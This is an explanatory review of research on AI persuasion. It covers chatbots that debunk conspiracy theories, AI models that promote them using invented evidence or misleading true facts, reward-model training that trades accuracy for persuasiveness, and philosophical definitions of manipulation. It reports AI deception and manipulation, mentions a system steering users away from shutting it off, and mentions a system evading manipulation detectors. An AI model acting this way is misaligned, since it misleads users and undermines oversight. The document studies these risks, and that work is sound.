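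These figures come from the original published analysis, which contained errors. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently, and that a mistake in merging code had added stray rows to the public dataset. The corrected data that Costello, Pennycook and Rand released in September 2026 include 2,044 people in the main analyses, down from 2,190. The accompanying summary still gives a reduction of about 20% that lasted two months. The best reassurance is that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students, who were not on the team, reproduced the results in two independent experiments, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*.

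Members of the original team have since extended the finding. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues report in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* that it holds for particularly old and entrenched beliefs. *Just the facts* (2025) varied the conversation in eight ways, and the effect persisted in most of them. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (2025) found that the effect doesn't depend on people knowing they are talking to a machine.

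The conversations seem to have worked mainly by supplying evidence. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of GPT-4's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading. But the model nearly always argued for the correct side, so the experiments don't show whether it would have been less persuasive arguing for the wrong one.

The study by Costello and colleagues came closest to testing persuasion towards a falsehood with the 1.2% of participants who named a real conspiracy, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's programme of mind-control experiments. GPT-4 had no detectable effect on their beliefs, but the group contained only about two dozen people, and the interval for the effect was more than 90 points wide. People may resist arguments against the truth, or GPT-4 may have admitted that these theories were true instead of arguing against them. Costello and colleagues named the difference between true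 and false content as a key open question.

Old conspiracy theories might be easy to debunk only because other people have already written the rebuttals. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones, recruiting 1,514 believers soon after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* reports that the chatbot could counter these theories too. The chatbot asked people to examine their own reasoning and admitted when nobody knew enough to draw a conclusion. So debunking doesn't require many ready-made rebuttals, but again no AI argued for the theories.

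### Talking people into them

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) adds the missing comparison between an AI arguing for conspiracy theories and one arguing against them. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rating it between 25 and 75 out of 100. The researchers randomly assigned them to an AI that argued for or against it. An automated fact-checker rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true, so the AI arguing against them was nearly always defending the correct position.

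In most conditions, the instructions allowed the AI to invent evidence. The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with almost all its safeguards removed, and the second used the standard version. The third used standard GPT-4o with instructions to make only accurate claims, and the fourth used newer models with their normal safeguards.

| Model | Allowed to invent evidence | Rise in belief when arguing for the theory, points | Fall in belief when arguing against it, points | False claims when arguing for it |
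|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | Yes | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | Yes | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o | No | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Yes | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Yes | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | Yes | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |

When the AI could lie, it was about as good at promoting conspiracy theories as at debunking them. The 95% intervals for the difference include a debunking advantage of at most about 1 point in the first experiment and 3.6 points in the second. In the fourth, Claude, Gemini and Grok changed belief by an average of about 20 points, both when promoting and when debunking.

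These experiments had no control group, because earlier control groups had hardly changed their minds. Belief in the 2024 control groups fell by 1% and 3%. A similar fall here would make debunking look slightly more effective than it was, and promotion slightly less effective.

In the first two experiments, people rated the arguments for conspiracy theories as stronger and more informative than the arguments against them. In the first, the AI that promoted a theory also raised people's trust in AI more than the debunking AI did. But in a pooled analysis of all four experiments, the debunking AI scored higher on similar ratings, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. People who already trusted AI changed their beliefs more, both when the AI promoted a theory and when it debunked one.

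The false beliefs were easy to correct. After the first experiment, the researchers told everyone who had heard the case for a conspiracy theory that the AI might have deceived them. A new chatbot then went through the false claims one by one. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the experiment. The conditions strongly favoured the correction, which came within minutes, addressed exactly what the person had heard, and was not followed by a counterargument. Someone who hears a false claim from a chatbot at home will usually get no such warning.

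We also don't know how long the false beliefs would have lasted, since the researchers couldn't ethically leave people misinformed for two months. If true beliefs last longer than false ones, truth could have a large advantage that these experiments didn't measure.

### What changed when the AI had to be accurate

Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate claims cut its effect in favour of conspiracy theories from 11.9 points to 4.6, but hardly changed its effect against them. The researchers had not preregistered this experiment separately, so they treat its results as exploratory.

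Some of the reduction came from the model failing to argue for the theory at all, which happened in 14.8% of the conversations that were supposed to promote one. It often began presenting facts and ended up on the other side, and belief fell by 14.4 points in these conversations. If *x* is the average rise in the other 85.2%, then:

0.852x − 0.148 × 14.4 = 4.55, so x ≈ 7.8

By this rough calculation, less persuasive arguments lowered the effect from 11.9 to 7.8 points, and conversations where the model didn't comply accounted for the rest of the drop. Costello and colleagues attribute the reduction largely to non-compliance, but the weaker arguments seem to matter at least as much. The model may have complied more often when a theory was plausible, in which case 7.8 points overstates the effect for a typical theory.

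The accurate version made nearly as many checkable claims per conversation, about 12.0 compared with 12.6, so the quality of its facts seems to have mattered, not just their number. A model defending a false theory with true facts will often have to use less impressive ones.

An AI can mislead people with true statements. For example, NASA lost the original recordings of the Apollo 11 broadcast. Someone could cite this as evidence that the Moon landing was faked and leave out that copies survive. Costello and colleagues call this *paltering*, using true statements to create a false impression. Even in the most accurate quarter of conversations, the AI raised belief in conspiracy theories by 10.7 and 11.5 points in the first two experiments and 5.1 in the third. A fact-checker who examines claims one at a time could find them all true and miss the deception.

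GPT-5.2 behaved as though it had the accuracy instruction even when the prompt allowed it to invent evidence. It argued for the conspiracy theory in only 21.4% of the conversations where it was told to, and in most of the others it argued against it. Belief in the theory fell by 14.0 points in these conversations. Truth therefore had a large advantage with GPT-5.2 in practice, but only because the model usually didn't argue for the falsehood. Claude, Gemini and Grok complied with the same instructions at least 88% of the time.

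### Training for persuasion and accuracy

A developer might make a model less accurate without asking it to lie. Hackenburg and colleagues looked for this effect in their 2025 study of political persuasion, in which models argued about 707 issues. They used software to check 466,769 claims, and its ratings agreed well with professional fact-checkers' ratings on a smaller set.

Most of the models' claims were accurate, with 81% scoring above 50 on a 100-point accuracy scale. But several changes that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence produced an average persuasive effect of 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be persuasive. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to focus on facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. It also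 made more than 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, and may have run out of facts it could state accurately.

Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models to persuade, in two ways. They fine-tuned some to imitate about 9,000 highly persuasive conversations. For others, they trained a reward model to predict how much a reply would change someone's view. The chatbot then generated at least 12 replies at each turn, and the software sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

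| Change | Persuasive effect, pp | Share of accurate claims, pp |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model chooses replies (Llama models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations (Llama models) | +0.3, not significant | +4.9 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Telling Llama 3.1 405B to fabricate information | −0.7, not significant | −2.5 |

The reward model learned only from changes in opinion, so nothing in its training favored accurate replies over equally persuasive inaccurate ones. With this reward model, a Llama model small enough to run on a laptop became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Someone can therefore get a persuasive AI without using a company's largest model, and can avoid the company's safeguards.

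Model size and personalisation mattered less. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that using ten times as much computing power to train a model would add 1.6 percentage points to its persuasive effect, and personalising its arguments added 0.4 points.

The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions had an estimated effect of 15.9 percentage points and made 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. The average across all conditions was 5.6 claims, of which 16.0% were inaccurate. The most persuasive combinations therefore made over three times as many accurate claims as the average (about 15.5 compared with 4.7) and about seven times as many inaccurate ones (about 6.6 compared with 0.9).

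The inaccurate claims may not be what persuaded people. After controlling for the total number of claims, Hackenburg and colleagues found no evidence that models making more inaccurate claims were more persuasive. Telling Llama to fabricate information didn't make it more persuasive either, but the instruction reduced the share of accurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test of how well fabrication works.

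A smaller study, *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026), found a different kind of training more effective. The researchers first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on conspiracy websites, mainly to stop it refusing requests to be persuasive. They then fine-tuned it on arguments from Anthropic's 2024 experiment. Among 835 Americans who read texts on ten political issues, this second stage increased the average change in attitude by 73%. A third stage, which trained the model to prefer the more persuasive of two arguments, had no detectable further effect.

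The large gain from fine-tuning may partly reflect a weak starting point, since a model trained on excerpts from conspiracy websites may not argue very well. Dalmiere and colleagues didn't measure the accuracy of the texts, so we can't tell from the study whether the texts became less accurate as they became more persuasive.

### Why truth might have an advantage

One interpretation of these findings is that facts persuade, so the side with more facts should usually win. The other is that people respond to anything that looks like a fact, so a liar can do just as well. The experiments with conspiracy theories mostly support the second interpretation when the AI is free to lie. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that listeners in the 2026 contests with expert humans could barely tell accurate persuaders from inaccurate ones.

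But the first interpretation is partly right when the AI has to be accurate. People seem to be persuaded by evidence, and there is usually less good evidence for a false claim. This may also explain why inaccurate claims didn't seem to make political arguments more persuasive, while removing them made arguments for conspiracy theories less persuasive. Plenty of true facts support either side of a debate about the pension age, but few support the claim that the Moon landing was fake, so making up facts helps a model more when it argues for that claim.

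On this view, truth has an advantage mainly because of limits on the persuader, and only slightly because of the listener's judgement. If so, being persuaded is better evidence that a claim is true when we know the adviser is unwilling or unable to lie. That evidence may be modest, since even the accurate version of GPT-4o raised belief in false theories.

Some evidence suggests that listeners contribute too. In the first experiment with conspiracy theories, 16% of people who heard the case against a theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for one. If equal numbers had heard each case, about 70% of the people who moved that far (16/23) would have heard the case against. But at least part of this difference may come from the scale, because participants began at about 55 on average and so had more room to fall than to rise. Anyone who started at 40 or higher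 could fall by 40 points, but nobody who started above 60 could rise by that much.

People were also more careful about what they would say in public. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote imaginary social media posts before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share them. After hearing the case against a theory, the share willing to post in its favour fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share willing to post against it rose by 22.2. After hearing the case for it, the share willing to promote it rose by less than 9 points with Claude, Gemini or Grok, and none of these increases were statistically significant.

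Costello and colleagues suggest that people worry about their reputation when they might be spreading something false. If real posts follow the same pattern, a false belief that an AI creates will spread less than a true one. But someone can vote or refuse a vaccine because of a false belief without posting about it.

### What a decisive test would vary

Conspiracy theories are an unusual sample of false claims. People have spent decades collecting arguments for the popular ones, and theories that nobody found convincing have mostly disappeared. A randomly chosen falsehood might be much harder for an AI to defend. Participants also chose theories they already found somewhat plausible, which may have made them more receptive to an AI that agreed with them.

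In these experiments, the true side was also nearly always the one saying that something hadn't happened. People may find it easier to accept a new suspicion than to give one up, or the reverse, and the experiments can't separate that from the effect of truth. A better test would include little-known conspiracies that happened, so that the true side would sometimes be the one saying that a conspiracy happened.

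Researchers could write pairs of unfamiliar claims that sound equally plausible, one true and one false, and randomly assign an AI to argue for or against each. They could separately vary whether the AI may invent evidence, while keeping the length of its messages and the number of factual statements in them constant. If true claims were more persuasive even when the AI could lie, people would be detecting something about the truth. If true claims were more persuasive only when the AI had to be accurate, the advantage would come from the ban on inventing evidence.

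The test should also vary what listeners can do. Almost nobody checks 20 claims during a five-minute chat, but a person making an important decision may look a few up or ask another chatbot. An opposing AI could also join the conversation, sometimes speaking first and sometimes last. So far, the corrections have always come second and been honest, so we don't know whether a dishonest AI could undo a true belief as easily as an honest one can correct a false belief.

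Using harmless subjects, such as the history of an obscure bicycle company, would make it easier to justify waiting a month before correcting the false beliefs, so researchers could find out whether true beliefs last longer. Even if true and false claims were equally persuasive, a study would need about 3,700 people to have an 80% chance of showing that they are within 2 points of each other. That estimate is based on how much responses varied in the first conspiracy experiment, which had 1,092 participants.

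## Telling manipulation from helpfulness

A chatbot can manipulate someone into believing the truth or give honest advice that turns out to be wrong, so whether a claim was true doesn't settle whether the persuader was helping or manipulating. Philosophers disagree about how to define manipulation, and their definitions give different answers in ordinary cases.

A surgeon's patient is hesitating about a heart operation. The surgeon tells him that he will probably die within two years without it, then asks him to imagine his daughter's wedding without him. She is worried about him and lets it show, and he agrees to the operation. Everything she told him was true, but imagining the wedding gave him no medical information, and it may have been what changed his mind.

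### What counts as manipulation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) groups most definitions by whether they treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. If manipulation has to bypass reason completely, as people imagine subliminal advertising does, the surgeon isn't manipulating her patient, because the patient heard her and thought about what she said. But people who nag or flatter wouldn't be manipulating anyone either, since their targets are also still thinking. Under a looser definition, which covers any influence that doesn't work through reasons, the surgeon is manipulating her patient, but so is anyone who dresses up for a job interview.

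One reply is that emotions can be part of good reasoning, since fear is a sensible response to danger. That seems right, but we would then need a way to tell which emotional appeals are manipulative, and the definition was supposed to provide one.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as "hidden influence", meaning influence that people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. By this definition, the surgeon isn't manipulating her patient, because he can see that she is appealing to his feelings and why. The definition also explains why subtler methods are troubling. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation if they hear that 90% of people survive it than if they hear that 10% die. A surgeon who picks the first wording for that reason is using an influence most patients wouldn't notice.

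This definition doesn't easily cover open tactics. A teenager who nags for a new phone hides nothing, yet we commonly call nagging manipulative. Some philosophers require only that the manipulator's intentions be hidden, but the teenager's intentions are obvious too.

Joel Rudinow's 1978 definition can include the teenager. He thinks manipulation works by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness, such as a parent's inability to hold out. Whether the surgeon manipulates her patient then depends on whether his love for his daughter is a weakness. It seems odd to call it one, since it is among his best reasons to stay alive. But if she knew that any mention of his family made him panic, and brought them up for that reason, many of us would call it manipulation. The definition therefore needs a separate account of what a weakness is.

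Another approach looks at who benefits. On a simple version, persuasion is good counsel if it serves the listener and manipulation if it serves the persuader at the listener's expense. The surgeon isn't manipulating her patient if the operation is a good idea, even if she earns a fee for it. But people can also manipulate someone for that person's own good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man who uses a manipulative tactic to stop a friend from returning to an abusive partner. He may be justified, but another way would still have been better.

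Robert Noggle's definition fits the surgeon's case best. In 1996, he described manipulation as trying to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. A belief falls short if it is false, attention if it dwells on something that matters little to the choice, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. Fear is appropriate when death is probable, so the surgeon isn't manipulating anyone. If the operation would only relieve mild discomfort, the same remark about the wedding would be manipulative. In *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, Werner (2024) considers Noggle's account the most significant recent attempt to clarify the concept.

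Noggle's original version didn't clearly cover nagging, which doesn't obviously give anyone a false belief or an unsuitable emotion. In 2025, he proposed that pressure works by getting people to act against their better judgement, which he also counts as a mistake. This may not cover every case, because a parent nagged into buying a phone may have made a sensible trade for a quiet evening.

The table applies the definitions to four things the surgeon might do, assuming that the operation really is the patient's best option.

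| What the surgeon does | Gets round his reasoning completely | Hidden | Plays on a weakness | Tries to cause a mistake | Serves her at his expense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes an honest emotional appeal | No | No | Only if love for his daughter is one | No | No |
| Says "90% survive" because it works better than "10% die" | No | Yes | Yes, a common bias | Perhaps | No |
| Makes clear that she will be upset if he refuses | No | No | If he is easily intimidated | If he gives in against his own judgement | No |
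| Exaggerates the danger of refusing | No | Yes | Not necessarily | Yes | No |

Two of the tests do not class her as manipulative even when she lies, so neither is enough by itself. The other tests differ mainly on whether applying pressure and choosing favourable wording count as manipulation, and a chatbot could easily do either.

Most of these definitions also depend on what the influencer intends, which is hard to establish for a chatbot. Michael Klenk's definition may be easier to apply. He thinks manipulators are negligent because they influence people without regard to whether their method reveals good reasons. This fits the reward model from the 2025 political experiments, which chose replies only by how persuasive they were likely to be. We can fault such a system, or its developers, without deciding whether a language model has intentions.

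*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) avoids the problem by defining rationally persuasive text and manipulative text. Rationally persuasive text is likely to change someone's beliefs, preferences or behaviour by giving them relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulative text does so by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to worsen their decision-making. Most of the researchers worked at Google DeepMind, but the paper is research, not company policy.

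The surgeon's appeal probably counts as rational, because El-Sayed and colleagues accept that good reasoning takes relevant emotions into account. But they concede that the distinction is hard to maintain in practice. In the same conversation, a fitness coach may cite solid evidence about exercise and also shame a client about their body. So it makes more sense to apply these labels to particular sentences or techniques than to whole conversations.

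### Persuasion nobody asked for

If manipulation consists of certain techniques, we could try to detect it by searching conversations for them. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) searched for persuasion techniques in conversations where users made ordinary requests for information and advice. They simulated 6,000 conversations with five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The opening questions came from 40 popular Reddit posts about marketing, politics, mental health and things people wanted explained simply. Language models also played the users, in 15 styles ranging from factual questions to emotional venting.

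Each model had instructions to be persuasive in some conversations and only minimal instructions in others. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the five models tested, then labelled the replies using a list of 40 persuasive techniques. Even without instructions to persuade, 7,654 of 7,657 AI replies contained at least one technique, compared with 63.4% of 372 popular human comments on the same posts.

The most common technique was the logical appeal, which appeared in 68.9% of the AI replies and 22.6% of the human ones. El-Sayed and colleagues count giving someone a reason as rational persuasion. A measure that flags 99.96% of replies can't separate the manipulative ones from the helpful ones. Poungpeth and colleagues also point out that a reply containing a technique isn't necessarily persuasive.

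Length may explain some of the difference. If 63.4% of human comments contain a technique, independently of one another, a text as long as three comments would contain at least one technique about 95% of the time (1 − 0.366³). The AI replies would have to be nearly eight times as long as the human comments for length alone to explain their figure. Counting techniques per 100 words would give a fairer comparison.

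The definitions also matter for individual replies. In an example from the paper, an AI tells a depressed student that over 20 million American adults have had a major depressive episode. Poungpeth and colleagues classify this as social proof, which means persuading people by pointing to what many others do or experience, but it could also be true and comforting. To judge whether it is manipulation on Noggle's definition, we would need to know whether the AI was trying to give the student a false belief or an unsuitable feeling, which we can't learn from the label alone.

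In conversations about mental health, encouragement appeared in 53.1% of the replies, compared with 19.6% across all subjects. The researchers worry that so much encouragement could validate harmful beliefs or discourage people from seeing a professional. That is plausible, but the experiment had no real users, so it can't show whether the replies would harm or help anyone.

The most useful result may be that when the models were told to persuade, the share of replies inviting reflection on the question fell from about 21% to 3.7%. Framing, which means presenting information in a way that favours one view, became 18.4 percentage points more common. A fall in invitations to reflect could be a better warning sign than the presence of persuasion, because someone who wants a particular answer has less reason to encourage second thoughts. It would still need testing on real conversations, since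 a manipulative system could easily add "but think it over" to every message.

Signs of sympathy are similarly ambiguous. In *I understand your perspective* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2025), three older models answered posts from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their views. Nearly all the replies contained expressions of trust, such as the phrase in the paper's title. These were much rarer in the human comments that had changed someone's mind. In 83% of cases, crowd workers judged the AI's argument more likely than the human one to change the poster's view. Saying "I understand your perspective" is not a reason to accept a conclusion, but it is also ordinary politeness, and the ratings don't show how much it affected the workers' preference.

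### If a persuader could convince anyone

Instead of examining techniques, we might look at results. If people come away convinced and are still glad months later, perhaps that shows the AI helped them. This becomes less reassuring as AI becomes more persuasive:

1. Someone's being convinced is evidence for a claim only if the persuader succeeds more often with true claims than with false ones.
2. A strong enough persuader convinces nearly everyone, whether the claim is true or false.
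3. Its success is therefore almost no evidence that the claim is true.
4. A strong enough persuader can also leave people pleased with how it treated them.
5. So neither their agreement nor their later approval shows whether it helped or manipulated them.

Suppose a persuader argues for 100 true claims and 100 false ones, each to a different person. If it succeeds 60% of the time with true claims and 20% with false ones, it convinces 80 people, 60 of them of a true claim. Someone it has convinced should therefore be 75% confident in the claim. If the rates are 95% and 90%, it convinces 185 people, 95 of them of a true claim, so someone it has convinced should be about 51% confident, barely more than the 50% that was justified before the conversation.

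When either persuader fails to convince someone, the chance that the claim was true is one in three (40 out of 120 for the weaker persuader and 5 out of 15 for the stronger), so their failures are equally informative about whether a claim is true. But the stronger one fails only 7.5% of the time, so its listeners rarely get this evidence.

The first premise follows from the rules of probability. The second is more doubtful because it combines how often a persuader succeeds with a separate property, whether it succeeds equally often with true and false claims. Only the ratio between the two success rates matters, so a persuader that convinces 10% of people whether its claim is true or false is as uninformative as one that convinces everyone.

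Persuasive strength matters because it can limit how many times more often a persuader succeeds with true claims than with false ones. If a listener starts from even odds and the persuader succeeds with a fraction *f* of false claims, being persuaded justifies a confidence of at most 1/(1 + *f*) that the claim is true, even if the persuader always succeeds with true ones. That limit is 83% when *f* is 20%, 67% when it is 50%, and 53% when it is 90%.

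A very persuasive system can keep *f* low by refusing to argue for false claims. Suppose it convinces 95% of people of true claims and would convince 90% of false ones, but refuses to argue for nine in ten false claims. Its overall success rate for false claims is then only 9%, so someone it has convinced can be 91% confident that the claim is true (95/104). GPT-5.2 partly did this in the conspiracy experiments, where it usually argued against the theories it was told to promote. But for listeners to rely on these refusals, the system has to recognise false claims, and listeners have to know that its operator hasn't removed the restriction.

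Current systems are also far from convincing everyone. In the policy chats, about half of the initial opponents were still unconvinced after talking to the AI. Their resistance means they can't be talked into just anything, but it doesn't make the AI's successes evidence that its claims are true. In the conspiracy theory experiments, AI that was free to lie was about as persuasive arguing for mostly false theories as arguing against them. So the first part of the argument already applies to some systems of ordinary strength.

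The premise about later approval has less evidence. AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes points out in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026) that a brainwashed person would be happy to have been brainwashed, so he thinks we should ask whether people would approve beforehand. This is a good reason to distrust later approval when the persuader may have changed what the person wants. This concern matters less when someone wanted a quieter washing machine, bought the one a chatbot recommended, and can hear whether it is quiet.

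Regret is good evidence of manipulation even when approval isn't good evidence of helpfulness. A commenter on Byrnes's post notes that a fair number of people agree to therapy or coaching and later feel manipulated by the therapist or coach. Very few persuaders could prevent all such regret. Approval is stronger evidence if the person has since heard the case against what they were told, preferably from someone unconnected to the persuader.

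### Byrnes's argument that there is no clear line

Byrnes also argues more generally that no principled line separates good counsel from manipulation, because human goals are changeable and not fully settled. If someone's goals were fixed, we could ask whether a conversation helped to achieve them. But a conversation can change what a person wants, and we can't use the new goals to judge whether the change was good.

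Byrnes thinks our ordinary idea of manipulation relies on a mistaken picture of free will. If Bob lies to someone about what a button does and that person presses it, we feel that the action came from Bob's will and that the other person was only his instrument. This treats a person's will as the start of the chain of causes. But people's decisions and deepest desires have causes too, including their biology and surroundings. He argues that the better an AI could predict how these causes affect a person, the less use it would have for a concept of manipulation that ignores them.

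He adds that the words partly express approval or disapproval. We call influence "counsel" when we like it and "manipulation" when we don't. Books on winning friends, for example, aren't marketed as guides to manipulating them. An AI with its own goal and a rule against manipulation might therefore gradually change people's values while classifying everything it did as helpful advice.

Byrnes considers several possible definitions and rejects them. One, which Max Harms proposed as a stopgap, compares what a person wants after talking to the AI with what they would have wanted if the AI had done nothing, and penalises any difference. Byrnes objects that even plain facts can change what people want. Harms replies that he means a person's basic values, not their plans. Telling someone that a shop is closed changes their plan to go there. Telling them harrowing stories about pigs may change how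 much they care about pigs, which is what he wants to prevent. Byrnes accepts that he may have overstated his objection, but he doesn't know how to build such a distinction into the kind of AI he studies.

Harms's rule would be safe, but it would also discourage some worthwhile conversations. A person who has never thought about farm animals may be grateful to anyone who makes them think about the subject, and Harms himself regrets that his rule would discourage even harmless talk about the history of philosophy.

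Another option is to ask what the person would conclude after unlimited time to reflect in good conditions. An AI would be giving counsel if it moved them towards that conclusion and manipulating them if it moved them away. But nobody knows what the conclusion would be, or whether there would be just one. Byrnes also wonders whether a person who reflected for that long would stay sane.

A third proposal is that the AI should provide information without trying to influence what people end up wanting. Byrnes finds this appealing but thinks it would make the AI a poor teacher. To explain a difficult idea, a teacher has to notice where the student is confused and keep trying until they understand. New beliefs can lead to new desires, so an AI that works hard to help someone understand is also influencing what they want.

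One commenter sensibly suggests that the AI could aim for people to understand the evidence and arguments fully, whatever they conclude. If they understood an argument and still rejected it, the AI would stop arguing for it. A teacher can do this when explaining the case for and against nuclear power, and an examiner can check whether students understood both sides without asking which they accept. The rule is harder to apply when a conclusion is plainly true, because a student who rejects it may have misunderstood something.

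Other commenters doubt that the concept of manipulation requires free will. One describes a party who tells falsehoods or partial truths to another with different preferences, predictably leading the other to act in the first party's favour. This is a clear account of deception, and it doesn't require an uncaused will. But it leaves open when it is acceptable to change the values of someone who has no false beliefs.

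Another suggested test is whether the outcome depends on the listener. Suppose a chatbot gives career advice to 100 people with different talents and circumstances, and nearly all of them decide to join the same company. The chatbot was probably steering them toward that company, even if it tailored its arguments to each person. This test works best for personal decisions, because 100 people can all agree on a fact, such as that the Moon landing happened, without being manipulated.

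We can also ask which ways of changing our minds we trust in advance. Many people don't want to try heroin, although they know they would probably enjoy it and want more, because they don't regard that as a legitimate way to acquire a desire. They may feel differently about a desire that comes from reading or travelling. A commenter who proposes this test thinks "legitimate" is a better target for AI developers than "not manipulative". Byrnes agrees this is a helpful way to think about the problem, but says it isn't a precise definition, since someone still has to decide which changes are legitimate.

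Several people reply that we don't need a precise definition of manipulation. One suggests telling an AI to report anything its user might consider manipulative, so the user can object. Another answers that a clever system might steer the user away from asking the question that would lead them to switch it off. The first thinks a system really motivated to follow the instruction wouldn't do this. Much of their disagreement is therefore about whether developers can reliably give an AI that motive, which a definition wouldn't settle.

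Philosophers have reached similar conclusions about vagueness without treating it as a disaster. Shlomo Cohen argues that there is no sharp boundary between manipulation and other influence, and that cases resemble the clear examples to varying degrees. Cass Sunstein thinks an approximate definition would be enough for a legal right against manipulation. These views are reasonable for people and today's chatbots, since most cases that matter aren't close to the boundary. Byrnes worries about a much more capable system that would search for the cases where our judgement fails, and he explicitly declines to comment on language models. His argument is a good reason not to rely on a rule against manipulation as the only safeguard for such a system, but it doesn't show that we can't recognise a lie or a guilt trip now.

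### Tests that don't rely on agreement

Researchers can test for manipulation in several ways without measuring whether the listener was convinced. The simplest is to check whether what the persuader said was accurate. This would catch the surgeon who exaggerates, and it matters because listeners in the policy chats could barely tell accurate persuaders from inaccurate ones. It would miss pressure, a slanted choice of true facts and the decision to say "90% survive". A stricter check would be to have someone who knows the subject read the conversation and list what the persuader should have told the listener but didn't.

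An influence that stops working once it is disclosed probably depended on people not knowing about it. The surgeon can say, "I'm telling you about the wedding because I want you to take this seriously," and her appeal will probably still work. She would find it more awkward to say that she quoted the survival rate because patients agree more often when they hear it.

To measure how much an argument's effect depends on people not noticing its method, researchers could tell some listeners beforehand what method the AI will use. Suppose a plain argument moves people 6 points without a warning and 5 with one, while an argument with slanted wording moves them 10 points without a warning and 5 with one. The warning reduces the plain argument's effect by 1 point, perhaps because it makes people generally suspicious, and reduces the slanted argument's effect by 5. If general suspicion accounts for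 1 of those 5 points, about 4 points of the slanted argument's effect would depend on people not noticing the method.

The warning has to describe the method or the aim. In the experiment with policy messages, telling people only that an AI wrote a message did little to reduce its effect. Disclosure also does nothing about open pressure, since someone can know why a chatbot keeps asking them to stay and still find it hard to leave.

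We can also test whether a system argues equally well for both sides. On a question of values, such as whether to keep the monarchy, a large difference suggests that the system favours one answer. An adviser that means to leave the choice to the user should be able to make a strong case for either. On a question of fact, equal success is a bad sign, because the system could convince the listener of a false answer as easily as the true one. Many political questions involve both facts and values, so the result can be hard to interpret.

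This test can also miss how a chatbot behaves when nobody asks it to take sides. It may write equally good essays for both sides and still favour one when a user asks for neutral advice. Researchers could look for this by having many people who initially lean different ways ask the same question, and recording which considerations the chatbot raises first and which it leaves out.

Because independent reviewers weren't in the conversation, they can take their time, look up claims and consult someone who disagrees. It probably helps to ask them specific questions, such as whether the AI exaggerated a danger or discouraged the user from talking to others, instead of whether it was manipulative. Anne Barnhill similarly thinks that in applied ethics, identifying the troubling feature is often more important than agreeing on a definition of manipulation.

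Reviewers can be persuaded too, especially if they see only the AI's side. El-Sayed and colleagues warn that long relationships with a chatbot allow persuasion in small and sometimes unnoticeable steps. A reviewer who reads one message at a time may miss this gradual influence.

People can also read only a small share of the conversations. If one conversation in 1,000 is manipulative, a reviewer who reads 1,000 chosen at random has a 63% chance of seeing at least one. Even a reviewer who recognises every case would have to read about 3,000 to raise that chance to 95%. Software will therefore have to choose many of the conversations that people read.

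El-Sayed and colleagues propose prompting or fine-tuning a language model to recognise manipulation. They also suggest using human feedback to train models not to manipulate, and examining a model's internal workings. These are plans for future work, and the paper doesn't show how well any of them perform. A chatbot trained against a detector might also learn to manipulate people in ways the detector misses, and the same risk affects automated judges of literature. Developers would need to keep some tests out of training and have people check the results.

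Lawmakers have to decide how much harm to require as well as which methods to prohibit. The European Union's ban on manipulative AI, in the draft wording that El-Sayed and colleagues quote, covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The technique must also appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause or be likely to cause significant harm. A chatbot that exaggerated a danger to get a patient to accept an operation he needed would probably fall outside this ban, even though it would be manipulating him by Noggle's definition.
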